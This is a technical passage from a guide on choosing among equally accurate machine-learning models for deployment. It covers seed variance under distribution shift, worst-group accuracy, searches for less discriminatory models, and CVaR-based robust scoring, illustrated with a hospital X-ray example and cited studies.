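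The medical examples follow the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each familiar camera, meaning their stated probabilities matched the true frequencies about equally well, but their calibration clearly differed on the new camera. Models for skin conditions also varied across skin types.

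D'Amour and colleagues also studied polygenic risk scores, which involved neither neural networks nor seeds. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so several variants may represent the same stretch of DNA equally well. The team built many scores with different representatives and ranked them by accuracy, first among British participants in a research database and then among non-British ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is weaker evidence of real differences than the spread on pixelated images, because the correlation could also be low if all the scores were about equally good and chance determined their order.

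Jordan found the same contrast between ordinary and shifted data after training 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. The table gives the estimated true standard deviation between runs, after subtracting the variation due to luck.

| Test images | True standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
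| ObjectNet, unusual angles and backgrounds | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The runs performed almost equally on images like those in training but differed more on every shifted set. This pattern defines underspecification, so Jordan's results agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues.

The models were nearly equal on ordinary photographs, which also helps explain why ordinary accuracy failed to predict accuracy on pixelated images. In Jordan's ImageNet runs, the observed standard deviation on ordinary photographs was 0.118 points, so only about 8% of the variance came from real differences between the models. Even if true ordinary accuracy completely determined accuracy on sketches, the observed ordinary scores would have a correlation of no more than about 0.29 with sketch accuracy. A larger set of ordinary images would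 measure true accuracy better, but the models would still differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

How much a team gains by choosing among seeds depends heavily on the shift. If the team could measure true accuracy exactly, the best of 50 seeds would typically beat the average by 2.25 standard deviations. That lead is less than 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, about 0.6 points on sketches and 5.4 points on the pixelated images in the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues. A hospital that expects only a mild shift may gain too little to justify the cost of the labels.

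*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found an even larger gap in speech recognition, after fine-tuning a model with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The word error rate, which counts mistakes per word spoken, differed by only 0.04 points across the seeds on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. All six runs began from the same weights, so the starting point can't explain the difference. The seed with the best audiobook score was the worst on Common Voice, but the audiobook scores were too close for their ranking to mean much.

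Ginjala and colleagues tested whether luck caused the spread between seeds by enlarging a set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They compared the accents with the highest and lowest error rates. The uncertainty in this comparison for a single run became nine times narrower, while the spread between seeds hardly changed. If luck had caused the spread, it would have shrunk too. Fine-tuning on a larger and more varied set of 960 hours reduced the seed's influence on differences between groups of speakers, but did not remove it. With only six seeds, the exact size of the spread remains uncertain.

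### Differences in proven robustness

Models trained from different seeds can also differ in resistance to small input changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change up to a given size would alter the model's answer. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten more to recognise frost in photographs of Mars. They tried to verify 100 inputs for each network, allowing five minutes per input. An input without a proof in that time counts against the network, so the score depends partly on how easily the program can analyse the network.

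The MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points in accuracy, but up to 28.9 points in certified robustness. To see whether the ranking would hold on new inputs, Le and Cao split the 100 inputs in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. The table covers the sizes of change they tested.

| | MNIST | Mars frost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in accuracy | 0.057 points | 0.198 points |
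| Standard deviation in certified robustness | 20.5 to 28.9 points | 4.9 to 11.8 points |
| Correlation between halves | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new inputs, depending on the dataset, and that more test data probably won't solve the problem. But the Mars results may have a different explanation, because with 100 inputs, luck can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. The MNIST spread is far above that, so its ranking should repeat, as it did. Most of the Mars spreads are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which luck could largely explain, and a ranking based mostly on luck won't repeat. If luck is the explanation, more inputs would help by making any real differences easier to see.

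Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation well. For the lowest Mars value, 0.31, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. The MNIST result is much more secure, since even its lowest value, 0.97, has an interval from about 0.86 to 0.99. Le and Cao describe the work as preliminary, and it covers only one small architecture.

They also object to choosing the seed with the highest certified robustness, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune and gives little confidence that the model has learned the structure of the problem. That is a good reason not to credit a training method with the score of its luckiest seed, but the objection is weaker for a team that has to deploy one model. The proofs apply to that model, and if its advantage holds on new inputs, the advantage is real even if it came from a lucky seed.

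### Checking whether a ranking repeats

A team can use the same split-half check on its own stress test. Suppose the X-ray team has 50 candidates from one recipe and 400 labelled images from the portable machine. It randomly divides the images into two halves of 200, keeping each patient's images together, then scores every candidate on both halves and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so only real differences between candidates make the scores rise and fall together. One split may be unusual, so the team repeats this with, say, 100 random splits and averages the correlations.

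If the standard deviation on each half is 3 points and r is 0.4, the covariance between the halves is 0.4 × 3² = 3.6. This is an estimate of V_true, so true accuracy on portable-machine images has a standard deviation of √3.6, or about 1.9 points. The full set of 400 images is more reliable than either half. The share of its variance that is real is

2r/(1 + r) = 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57.

A candidate that beats the average by 5.6 points on all 400 images would then have an expected true advantage of 0.57 × 5.6, or about 3.2 points. If r were only 0.05, the same lead would imply an expected true advantage of about half a point, and the team would need more images to rank the candidates usefully.

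The check works poorly with few candidates. In a single split, ten equally good candidates would produce a correlation outside ±0.63 about 5% of the time, while for 50 candidates the limits are ±0.28. A team with two or three candidates should instead apply the paired test for accuracy to the stress-test images. If the candidates come from several recipes, the team should also calculate r within each recipe, because a difference between architectures can make the overall ranking repeat even when the seed has no effect.

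A ranking that repeats on one kind of data may not hold on another. In Jordan's ImageNet runs, accuracy on sketches had almost no relation to accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). The strongest relation was between sketches and ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which also contains many sketch-like images. A hospital that expects both a new X-ray machine and a different group of patients therefore needs to test its candidate models separately for each change.

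## Comparing candidates on subpopulations

Some changes a hospital expects affect only the mix of patients and machines already in its data. The team can prepare for these without new images by scoring each candidate on each group in the validation set. If group g makes up a share q_g of the cases and a model has accuracy a_g on it, the model's average accuracy is Σ q_g a_g. This average is lowest when every case comes from the model's worst group, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest average that any change in the mix could produce. It is 70% for model A and 86% for model B.

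This holds only while accuracy within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a small group of bird photographs, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it tested.

### Choosing the groups

The team should choose its groups before it sees any results by group, because there are so many ways to divide patients that some division will favour almost any model. The obvious groups to start with are those the errors would affect, such as patients of each sex, age band and clinic. The team should then add groups on which models are known to be weak. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of imbalance in training data that can leave a model weak on some group, and these can serve as a checklist.

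| Imbalance in the training data | Example for the X-ray team |
|---|---|
| An attribute goes with a label | Most portable-machine images show pneumonia |
| An attribute is rare | Few images are of children |
| A label is rare | Few images show pneumonia at all |
| An attribute is missing | The hospital bought a new machine after training |

The validation set has no images from the new machine, so testing that case requires new data.

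When an attribute is correlated with the label, the team should define groups by both. Suppose 160 of the 200 portable-machine images show pneumonia and 40 do not. A model that labels every portable-machine image as pneumonia is 80% accurate on that machine, which looks tolerable, but it is wrong on all 40 images that don't show it.

Some papers combine several attributes into one score. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) divides the cases into four groups for each two-valued attribute, one for each pairing of attribute value and label. It takes the lowest of the four accuracies, then averages these minimums over the attributes. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 60% by machine and 90% by sex would score 75%, so a team using this average should also look at the figure for each attribute.

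*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even the best possible predictor may have unequal error rates when groups differ in their inputs, so a gap between groups doesn't prove that a model is faulty. Comparing two candidates on the same group avoids much of this difficulty, since both are tested on the same cases.

### What selecting by the worst group changes

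Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They cite a 2022 study by Idrissi and colleagues in which choosing by average validation accuracy, without group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. For teams without group labels, Yang and colleagues also tested choosing by worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever label the model gets right least often and needs only the ordinary labels.

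The table shows how much worst-group test accuracy each selection rule lost compared with the ideal choice, the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-label accuracies.

| Rule for choosing | Average of six datasets | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CelebA (portraits) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
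| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 points | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Rare labels seem to explain most of the loss from choosing checkpoints by overall accuracy. The loss was 14 to 31 points on the four datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having imbalanced labels, and 2 and 5 points on the other two. When one label is rare, a checkpoint can miss most of the rare cases and still score well overall. However, the checkpoints' average accuracies could differ widely, so a team choosing among tied models should expect a smaller gain from using a different criterion.

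Worst-class accuracy can miss a weak group inside a large class. If 1,800 validation images show no pneumonia and 40 of them come from portable machines, a model that gets all 40 wrong loses only 2.2 points of accuracy on that class. Later work still uses group labels where they exist. *ProME* trains without them but uses them in validation to select models. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) found that group labels in the validation data further improved its worst-group results, but its method can also train on those examples, so better selection may not explain the whole gain.

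Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Three invented models, tested on 50 patients with pneumonia and 950 without, show how this can happen.

| | Pneumonias found | False alarms | Accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
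| Model C | 30 | 19 | 96.1% | 60% | 61% |
| Model D | 45 | 34 | 96.1% | 90% | 57% |
| Model E | 45 | 95 | 90.0% | 90% | 32% |

Worst-class accuracy does not distinguish D from E, although E raises nearly three times as many false alarms. The tolerance on average accuracy rules E out. Between tied models such as C and D, each extra pneumonia case found comes with about one extra false alarm, so precision falls only slightly.

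### Small groups and bad luck

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy scores, so it tends to understate a model's true accuracy on its worst group. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate on each of ten groups, and the team tests it on 100 images from each. Each group's score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 85%, and about one time in five it will be 83% or less. With 400 images per group, the lowest score would average about 88%.

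This error affects every candidate, but not equally, so it hides real differences between them. Suppose a second model is 85% accurate on one group and about 90.6% on the other nine, so that its average is also 90%. Its true worst-group accuracy is 5 points below the first model's. On samples of 100 per group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 84%, compared with about 85% for the first model. The measured gap is this small because at least one of the first model's equally accurate groups almost always gets an unlucky sample.

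Choosing among many seeds increases the role of luck. By Jordan's formula, the accuracy of equally good seeds with 10% error would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points on a group of 100 images. The best of 50 such seeds would typically beat their average on that group by 5 points through luck alone.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, found evidence that the number of groups affects which validation score works best for selection. They redrew photographs in different artistic styles and treated each pairing of subject and style as a group. In training, each subject appeared mostly in one style. On a collection of textures, they chose training settings by worst-group accuracy, the average accuracy of the three worst groups, or overall accuracy on validation data. They then measured worst-group accuracy on test data, with 50 runs for each number of groups.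 From 16 groups upward, choosing by the average of the three worst groups gave better results than choosing by the single worst. With 64 groups, even choosing by overall accuracy gave slightly better results than choosing by worst-group accuracy.

The trouble arose partly because worst-group accuracy was often close to zero when there were many groups, which gave the automatic search little information for comparing settings. A hospital comparing finished models at 70% and 86% doesn't have that problem, but its accuracy estimates are still noisy.

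The unweighted mean of the group accuracies is a less noisy alternative to the minimum. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that the mean rose with worst-group accuracy in its experiments, as Yang and colleagues had earlier. With ten groups of 100, the mean's standard error is just under 1 point, about half the variation in the minimum. But the mean would be 90% for both the even and the uneven model above, so it suits a first ranking better than a final choice between close candidates.

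### Getting more from small groups

The team can apply the paired test from the comparison of A and B within a single group. On the 200 portable-machine images, A gets 140 right and B gets 172. If only A is right on 10 of them and only B on 42, McNemar's statistic is 32²/52 = 19.7, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. Naming the group in advance keeps the choice of group from depending on which one came out worst.

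If the team tests several groups, it needs a stricter threshold, just as it does when it tests many candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which raises the threshold for ten groups to 7.88. B's lead on the portable machine passes easily. The correction makes smaller differences harder to detect, which is a reason to name only a few groups that are known to matter.

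Another method, called shrinkage, pulls each group's score towards the overall mean, and pulls harder where the group is small. Suppose the scores of ten groups of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points around a mean of 90%. Their variance is 16, of which luck accounts for 3² = 9, so an estimated 7 is real. A group that scored 82% then has an estimated accuracy of

90 − (7/16) × 8 = 86.5%.

For a group of 400 images, the luck variance is only 2.25, and the same score would give 90 − (7/9.25) × 8, or about 84%. These estimates are usually closer to the truth on average than the raw scores. But they can hide harm, because they raise the score of a small group on which the model really fails. If the team has reason to think one group, such as infants, differs from the others, it should not pull that group's score towards theirs.

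Often the best remedy is to label more cases from the small group. Detecting a 5-point gap between two models that disagree on 15% of a group's images takes about 2.8² × 0.15/0.05², or 470 images from that group. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would need 9,400 images to include them. The team can instead label extra images from that group alone, then weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall average. The labels need checking too, because in a group of 50 images, three wrong labels would lower a perfect model's measured accuracy by 6 points.

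### Shuffling the group labels

Before ranking many candidates by their scores on a group, the team can check whether those scores vary more than chance would explain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* did this for ten models that classify skin conditions from photographs. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the layers added for fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues divided the test photographs by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it responds to sunlight, and measured how much accuracy on each skin type varied between models.

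The models varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but smaller groups show more variation by chance alone. To account for this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs many times. Each shuffle made random groups of the same sizes as the real ones and left the models' answers unchanged. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the models varied at least as much as they did on the real group.

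| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation on type IV exceeded what shuffling usually produced. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it would not remain significant after correction for four groups, since four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value this low. The high p-value for type V is only weak evidence that the models perform alike there, because 109 photographs are too few to reveal any but large differences. Results could also vary more by luck on a group of unusually hard photographs, and shuffling doesn't correct for difficulty. Splitting the type IV photographs in half and checking whether the models' ranking repeats would help show whether the differences are real.

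The X-ray team can run the same test on its 50 candidates and 200 portable-machine images. If shuffled groups of 200 often show as much variation as the real group, the team has no basis for ranking the candidates on that machine until it has more labels.

### Searching for weak groups

People can't name every weak group in advance, so some methods search for them. The simplest tries combinations of recorded attributes, such as women over 70 on the portable machine, and lists those with the highest error. Another fits a small decision tree to predict which cases the model gets wrong, and each branch describes a group. For images without recorded attributes, a program can cluster the network's internal representations and look for clusters with many errors. Someone then has to work out what the images in those clusters share.

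These searches can find groups with low scores even when the model is equally accurate on every group. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 760 groups defined by a pair of attributes and their values. If a model were 90% accurate on every group and each group had 100 images, the lowest group score would be about 80% by chance, or somewhat higher because the groups overlap. A score of 80% on the images used for the search is therefore weak evidence that the model is less accurate on that group.

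The team should search one part of its data for weak groups, then test the few it finds on another part, correcting for multiple comparisons only across those few. If the groups are clusters, the team must also decide before the second test what rule will assign new images to them. If a group's low accuracy was due to chance, its accuracy on the new images will return to about 90%.

If the team searches only for groups where candidate A fails, candidate B will look better on them even if it has just as many weak groups. It is fairer to search for groups where the average error of all the candidates is high, or to find each candidate's weak groups separately and then test every candidate on all of them.

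### Equally accurate but less discriminatory models

Lenders, landlords and employers may also face a question of discrimination when choosing among tied models. US civil rights law has long recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The plaintiff first shows the disparity, and the firm then shows a business need for its practice. The plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need with less disparity. Courts usually measure disparity by selection rates, such as the share of applicants in each group who get a loan, rather than by accuracy.

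*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that a firm can't call its model necessary if it could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. Such a model almost always exists, unless the firm chose the least discriminatory one by luck, because tied models can approve different people. Firms already train and compare many models, while plaintiffs lack the data and money to do so. Black and colleagues conclude that firms should have a duty to make a reasonable search before deployment and to adopt the less discriminatory model they find.

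Federal enforcement has since moved in the opposite direction. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. In October, civil rights and community groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing fair lending protections, according to an announcement from one of the organisations representing them, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The moral argument doesn't depend on enforcement, since a lender with two equally good models would still need a reason to keep the one that rejects more Black applicants.

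The case of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applications, shows how much depends on the definition of a tie between models. An independent monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, then searched subsets of the model's inputs and different training settings for alternatives. It found several models with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the uncertainty interval of the original's. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and the two sides reached an impasse. Upstart's objection has some statistical merit, because an interval from a small sample is wide enough to include models that are really worse. A non-inferiority test with a tolerance agreed in advance would have given both sides a clearer standard.

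Firms may also object that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate when they do. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ sets the weight given to false positives. If two groups of equal size have repayment rates of 60% and 40%, and λ = 1, a rule with equal selection rates can reach a utility of at most 0.8. A model that approves 85% of those who would repay and 15% of those who wouldn't has a utility of 0.7, so in principle an equally useful rule with no disparity exists. A model with rates of 95% and 5% has a utility of 0.9, so removing its disparity completely would lower its utility. Because the calculation assumes that the firm knows who will repay, it doesn't show that anyone could train such a rule.

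Laufer and colleagues tested whether a search works on new applicants. They retrained models with new seeds or resampled training data, drew 100 of them, and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on an evaluation set. They then compared it with the average of the 100 on fresh test data. The Adult dataset is about who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit is about who is creditworthy.

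| Data and search | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Chosen model had the least disparity on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% of the time |
| Adult, logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
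| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 | −0.6 to +0.3 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

The reductions were statistically significant on Adult but not on German Credit. On German Credit, the search found the least disparate model about 1% of the time, no better than picking one of the 100 at random. German Credit is much smaller than Adult and had little disparity to begin with. The search also ignored utility, which a team choosing among tied models would not do.

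Even on Adult, the firm often passed over a model that later proved less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms for considering and rejecting such a model. A plaintiff who has seen the real applicants could search through models that looked identical beforehand and present whichever turned out best. To guard against this, Laufer and colleagues would judge a firm's past conduct by the data it had before deployment.

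Other objections concern fairness to individuals. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reviews the worry that a decision is arbitrary if an equally accurate model would have reversed it. That worry applies at least as strongly to a model picked by random seed. Some critics compare choosing the less discriminatory model to affirmative action, which the US Supreme Court struck down in college admissions. Black and colleagues reply that a firm comparing the overall effects of several models is not deciding any individual's application by race.

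*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test of whether a better alternative exists, meaning a model that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, with a real improvement in one of these respects. The test assumes that no such model exists unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so a firm with little data could pass even when a fairer model was available.

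## Worst-case measures from robust optimisation

Worst-group accuracy protects only the groups that the team has named and recorded. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, can also cover groups that nobody has named. Researchers mostly use it to train models, but a team can use the same idea to score finished ones. The team states a set 𝒬 of distributions that might occur in use, called the uncertainty set, and scores each candidate by its largest average loss over that set:

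R(θ) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss of model θ],

where E_Q is the average when cases follow the distribution Q. If 𝒬 contains only the source distribution, R is the ordinary average loss. If it contains every mix of the named groups, R is the loss on the worst group.

### The worst fraction of cases

𝒬 is often the set of all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the source data. The worst such subpopulation consists of the cases with the highest losses, so the score is the average loss over the worst fraction α. This measure, which comes from finance, is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). An invented example with two models and ten test cases shows what CVaR adds.

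| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.3 on all ten cases | 0.1 on nine cases, 2.1 on one |
| Average loss | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average over the worst fifth | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The worst fifth is two cases, and for G their average is (2.1 + 0.1)/2. A general formula also works when α is not a whole number of cases:

CVaR_α = min over η of {η + E[(loss − η)₊]/α},

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why, note that a case can count for at most 1/α times its original weight in a subpopulation of this size. For any number η, the subpopulation's average loss is therefore at most η + E[(loss − η)₊]/α. This upper bound is exact when η is the cutoff for the worst fraction. For G the cutoff is 0.1. Only one case in ten exceeds it, by 2.0, so the formula gives 0.1 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.1.

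Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that CVaR is at least as high as the loss on the worst group, provided that every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low loss on every such group, including groups that nobody has identified. *SHARP* (2026) uses CVaR to compare language models, averaging a harm score over the worst 5% of prompts.

The disadvantage is noise, because at α = 5% a score from 2,000 images depends mainly on 100 of them. The team can resample the images many times and recalculate both models' scores each time to get an interval for the difference. If it used the same data to pick a shortlist, it also has to allow for that selection. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) gives bounds on the whole distribution of a shortlisted model's scores, and these bounds remain valid after the selection.

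### Why tied error rates stay tied

CVaR cannot separate tied models if the loss records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model has error rate e, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. If e is less than α, the worst subpopulation includes every wrong case, and they make up e/α of it. If e is at least α, the subpopulation can consist entirely of wrong cases. The worst-case error is therefore

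min(1, e/α).

The CVaR formula gives the same result. For η between 0 and 1, the bound η + e(1 − η)/α is linear in η, so its minimum is the smaller of its two endpoint values, e/α and 1.

A had an error rate of 10.2% and B had 10.4% on the X-ray team's original validation mix, in which 10% of the images came from the portable machine. With α = 20%, their worst-case errors are 51% and 52%, so A still looks slightly better, even though it is 16 points less accurate on the portable machine. With α = 5%, both worst-case errors are 100%.

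*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved that the ranking also stays the same for a large family of uncertainty sets based on f-divergences, which measure how far a reweighting departs from the original distribution, except that models whose worst-case errors reach 100% are tied. A team that chooses training settings by worst-case error will therefore pick those with the lowest ordinary error.

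The loss −ln p can break the tie because it also depends on confidence, but the model with the lowest loss may not have the highest worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues tested this on CelebA, using networks that recognise blond hair in portraits. They defined 16 overlapping groups, saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and compared ways of choosing a checkpoint. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

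| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| CVaR, ignoring the highest losses | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% |

Selecting by CVaR did no better here than selecting by average accuracy, and both did far worse than selecting with group labels. For two other training methods, selecting by CVaR gave somewhat better checkpoints than average accuracy, but the differences were within the margin of error. Zhai and colleagues explain that CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so the two can move in opposite directions. They also infer from the theorem by Hu and colleagues that no rule can be provably better than average accuracy without some assumption about the groups.

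Later results support this. *Contextures* (2025) still calls selection without group information an open problem. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested a training method that put extra weight on the hardest individual cases without using group information. The resulting model had 89.9% accuracy on average but only 18.5% on its worst group.

### Worst subpopulations defined by features

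*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids the problem by restricting which subpopulations count. The team picks a set of features Z, such as age and type of machine. Cases with the same values of Z must get the same weight, so a subpopulation can no longer consist of just the cases that a model gets wrong. The score is then the CVaR of μ(Z), the expected loss for cases with features Z.

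If Z is the machine and α = 20%, the worst fifth of the X-ray data consists of all the portable-machine images and an equal number from the fixed machine. A's error on that mix is (30 + 8)/2 = 19% and B's is (14 + 10)/2 = 12%, so the two models are no longer tied. The gap depends on keeping Z fairly coarse, because if Z identifies every image and its label, the team can again reweight individual cases freely.

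The difficulty is that the team observes each case's loss but not μ(Z). For two machines, it can average the losses on each. If Z includes age, weight and exposure settings, hardly any two patients share the same values, so the team has to train a second model to predict the candidate's loss from Z. Li and colleagues divide the validation data into several parts and hold out each in turn:

1. They train the loss predictor on the other parts and find the cutoff for the highest fraction α of its predictions.
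2. They calculate the CVaR of the predicted losses on the held-out part.
3. They add a correction, which is the average of actual minus predicted loss among the held-out cases above the cutoff.

The method then averages the results over the parts. The correction largely replaces predicted losses with actual ones, so the estimate is close to the average actual loss of the cases that the predictor placed in the worst fraction. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even if the predictor's error shrinks more slowly, and the method gives a confidence interval.

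A predictor that misses the weak subpopulation will make a model look more robust than it is, because any other subpopulation of that size has a lower average loss. The team should use the same features and the same kind of predictor for every candidate, and check that the predictor can find a weakness the team already knows about.

Li and colleagues tried the method on four networks that sort satellite images into 62 types of land use. Three started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the fourth started from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. The validation images were from 2013 or earlier, and the later images were from 2016 to 2018.

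| | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Later accuracy | Later accuracy in Africa | Later loss in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

The second DenseNet had the lowest average validation loss. The CLIP-based network scored best on the worst-subpopulation measure, by a margin that grew as α shrank, and it also did best on the later images. The worst-subpopulation score therefore identified the right model in the kind of choice the X-ray team faces, but only once, among four models. Other researchers had already found CLIP unusually robust, so the experiment doesn't show that the score could choose among models that differ only in their random seed.

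The method may also show no difference between models. When predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, a linear model did about as well as three alternatives, even on the worst 5%. That supports choosing the simplest model, but all four had losses on the worst 5% of up to six times their average loss.

### Choosing α and a plausible set

A team can set α to the share of the data made up by the smallest group it wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, so Li and colleagues suggest α = 5% for a team that wants good results for all such groups.

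The team can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which a model meets it. Suppose the hospital will accept 15% error in any mix of its two machines. For α of at least 10%, A's worst-case error is (8 + 2.2/α)%, so it meets the limit only for subpopulations of about 31% of cases or more. B's error never exceeds 14%, so it meets the limit for subpopulations of any size. A plot of the score against α shows whether the preferred model depends on the choice of α.

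A very small α makes the score noisy and may not help even the smallest groups. The smallest group in the CelebA dataset makes up about 0.8% of the data. When Zhai and colleagues trained models on this dataset, worst-group accuracy was highest with a much larger α, which was 25% for the methods that ignored the highest losses. Those results concern training, but they are a reason to try larger values of α when scoring too.

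DRO can also be too pessimistic, since the uncertainty set may contain distributions that would never occur. In a laboratory testing example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the worst 20% subpopulation is one where doctors always test healthy patients and never sick ones. The paper instead describes each shift by a few parameters, so a team can consider, say, a limited change in how often doctors order a test. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets users state which variables may change and which stay fixed, though Li and colleagues dispute the proof behind its estimator.

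Another response is to learn the worst case. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) trains a second model, called the adversary, to find data that are hard for the first model but still close to the source data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses such adversaries to judge which of two models is more robust. Zhai and colleagues note that models chosen this way still did much worse than models chosen using known groups.

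Robust satisficing fixes an acceptable loss, then keeps the loss from rising quickly as the distribution moves away from the source, so it doesn't require setting the size of the shift. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) applies this to a combination of models. In one experiment, the method scored 77.6 without a shift and 72.0 at the largest shift, compared with 78.5 and 67.1 for ordinary training. By the earlier formula for the tolerance, giving up 0.9 points to gain 4.9 is worthwhile if the chance of the large shift is above about 16%.

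### Wrong labels and outliers

Mislabelled cases often have the highest losses, so they can dominate a worst-case score. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 X-rays have the wrong label and all of them fall in each model's worst 5%. A model that gives each wrong label a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on each image, while a model that gives them 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. These 20 images alone raise the first model's CVaR by 0.46 relative to the second's, even though its predictions for them were better.

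Zhai and colleagues showed how sensitive DRO training is on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. DRO was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training until they removed the 1,000 cases with the highest losses from the 5,049 training cases. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly worse, but DRO became much worse.

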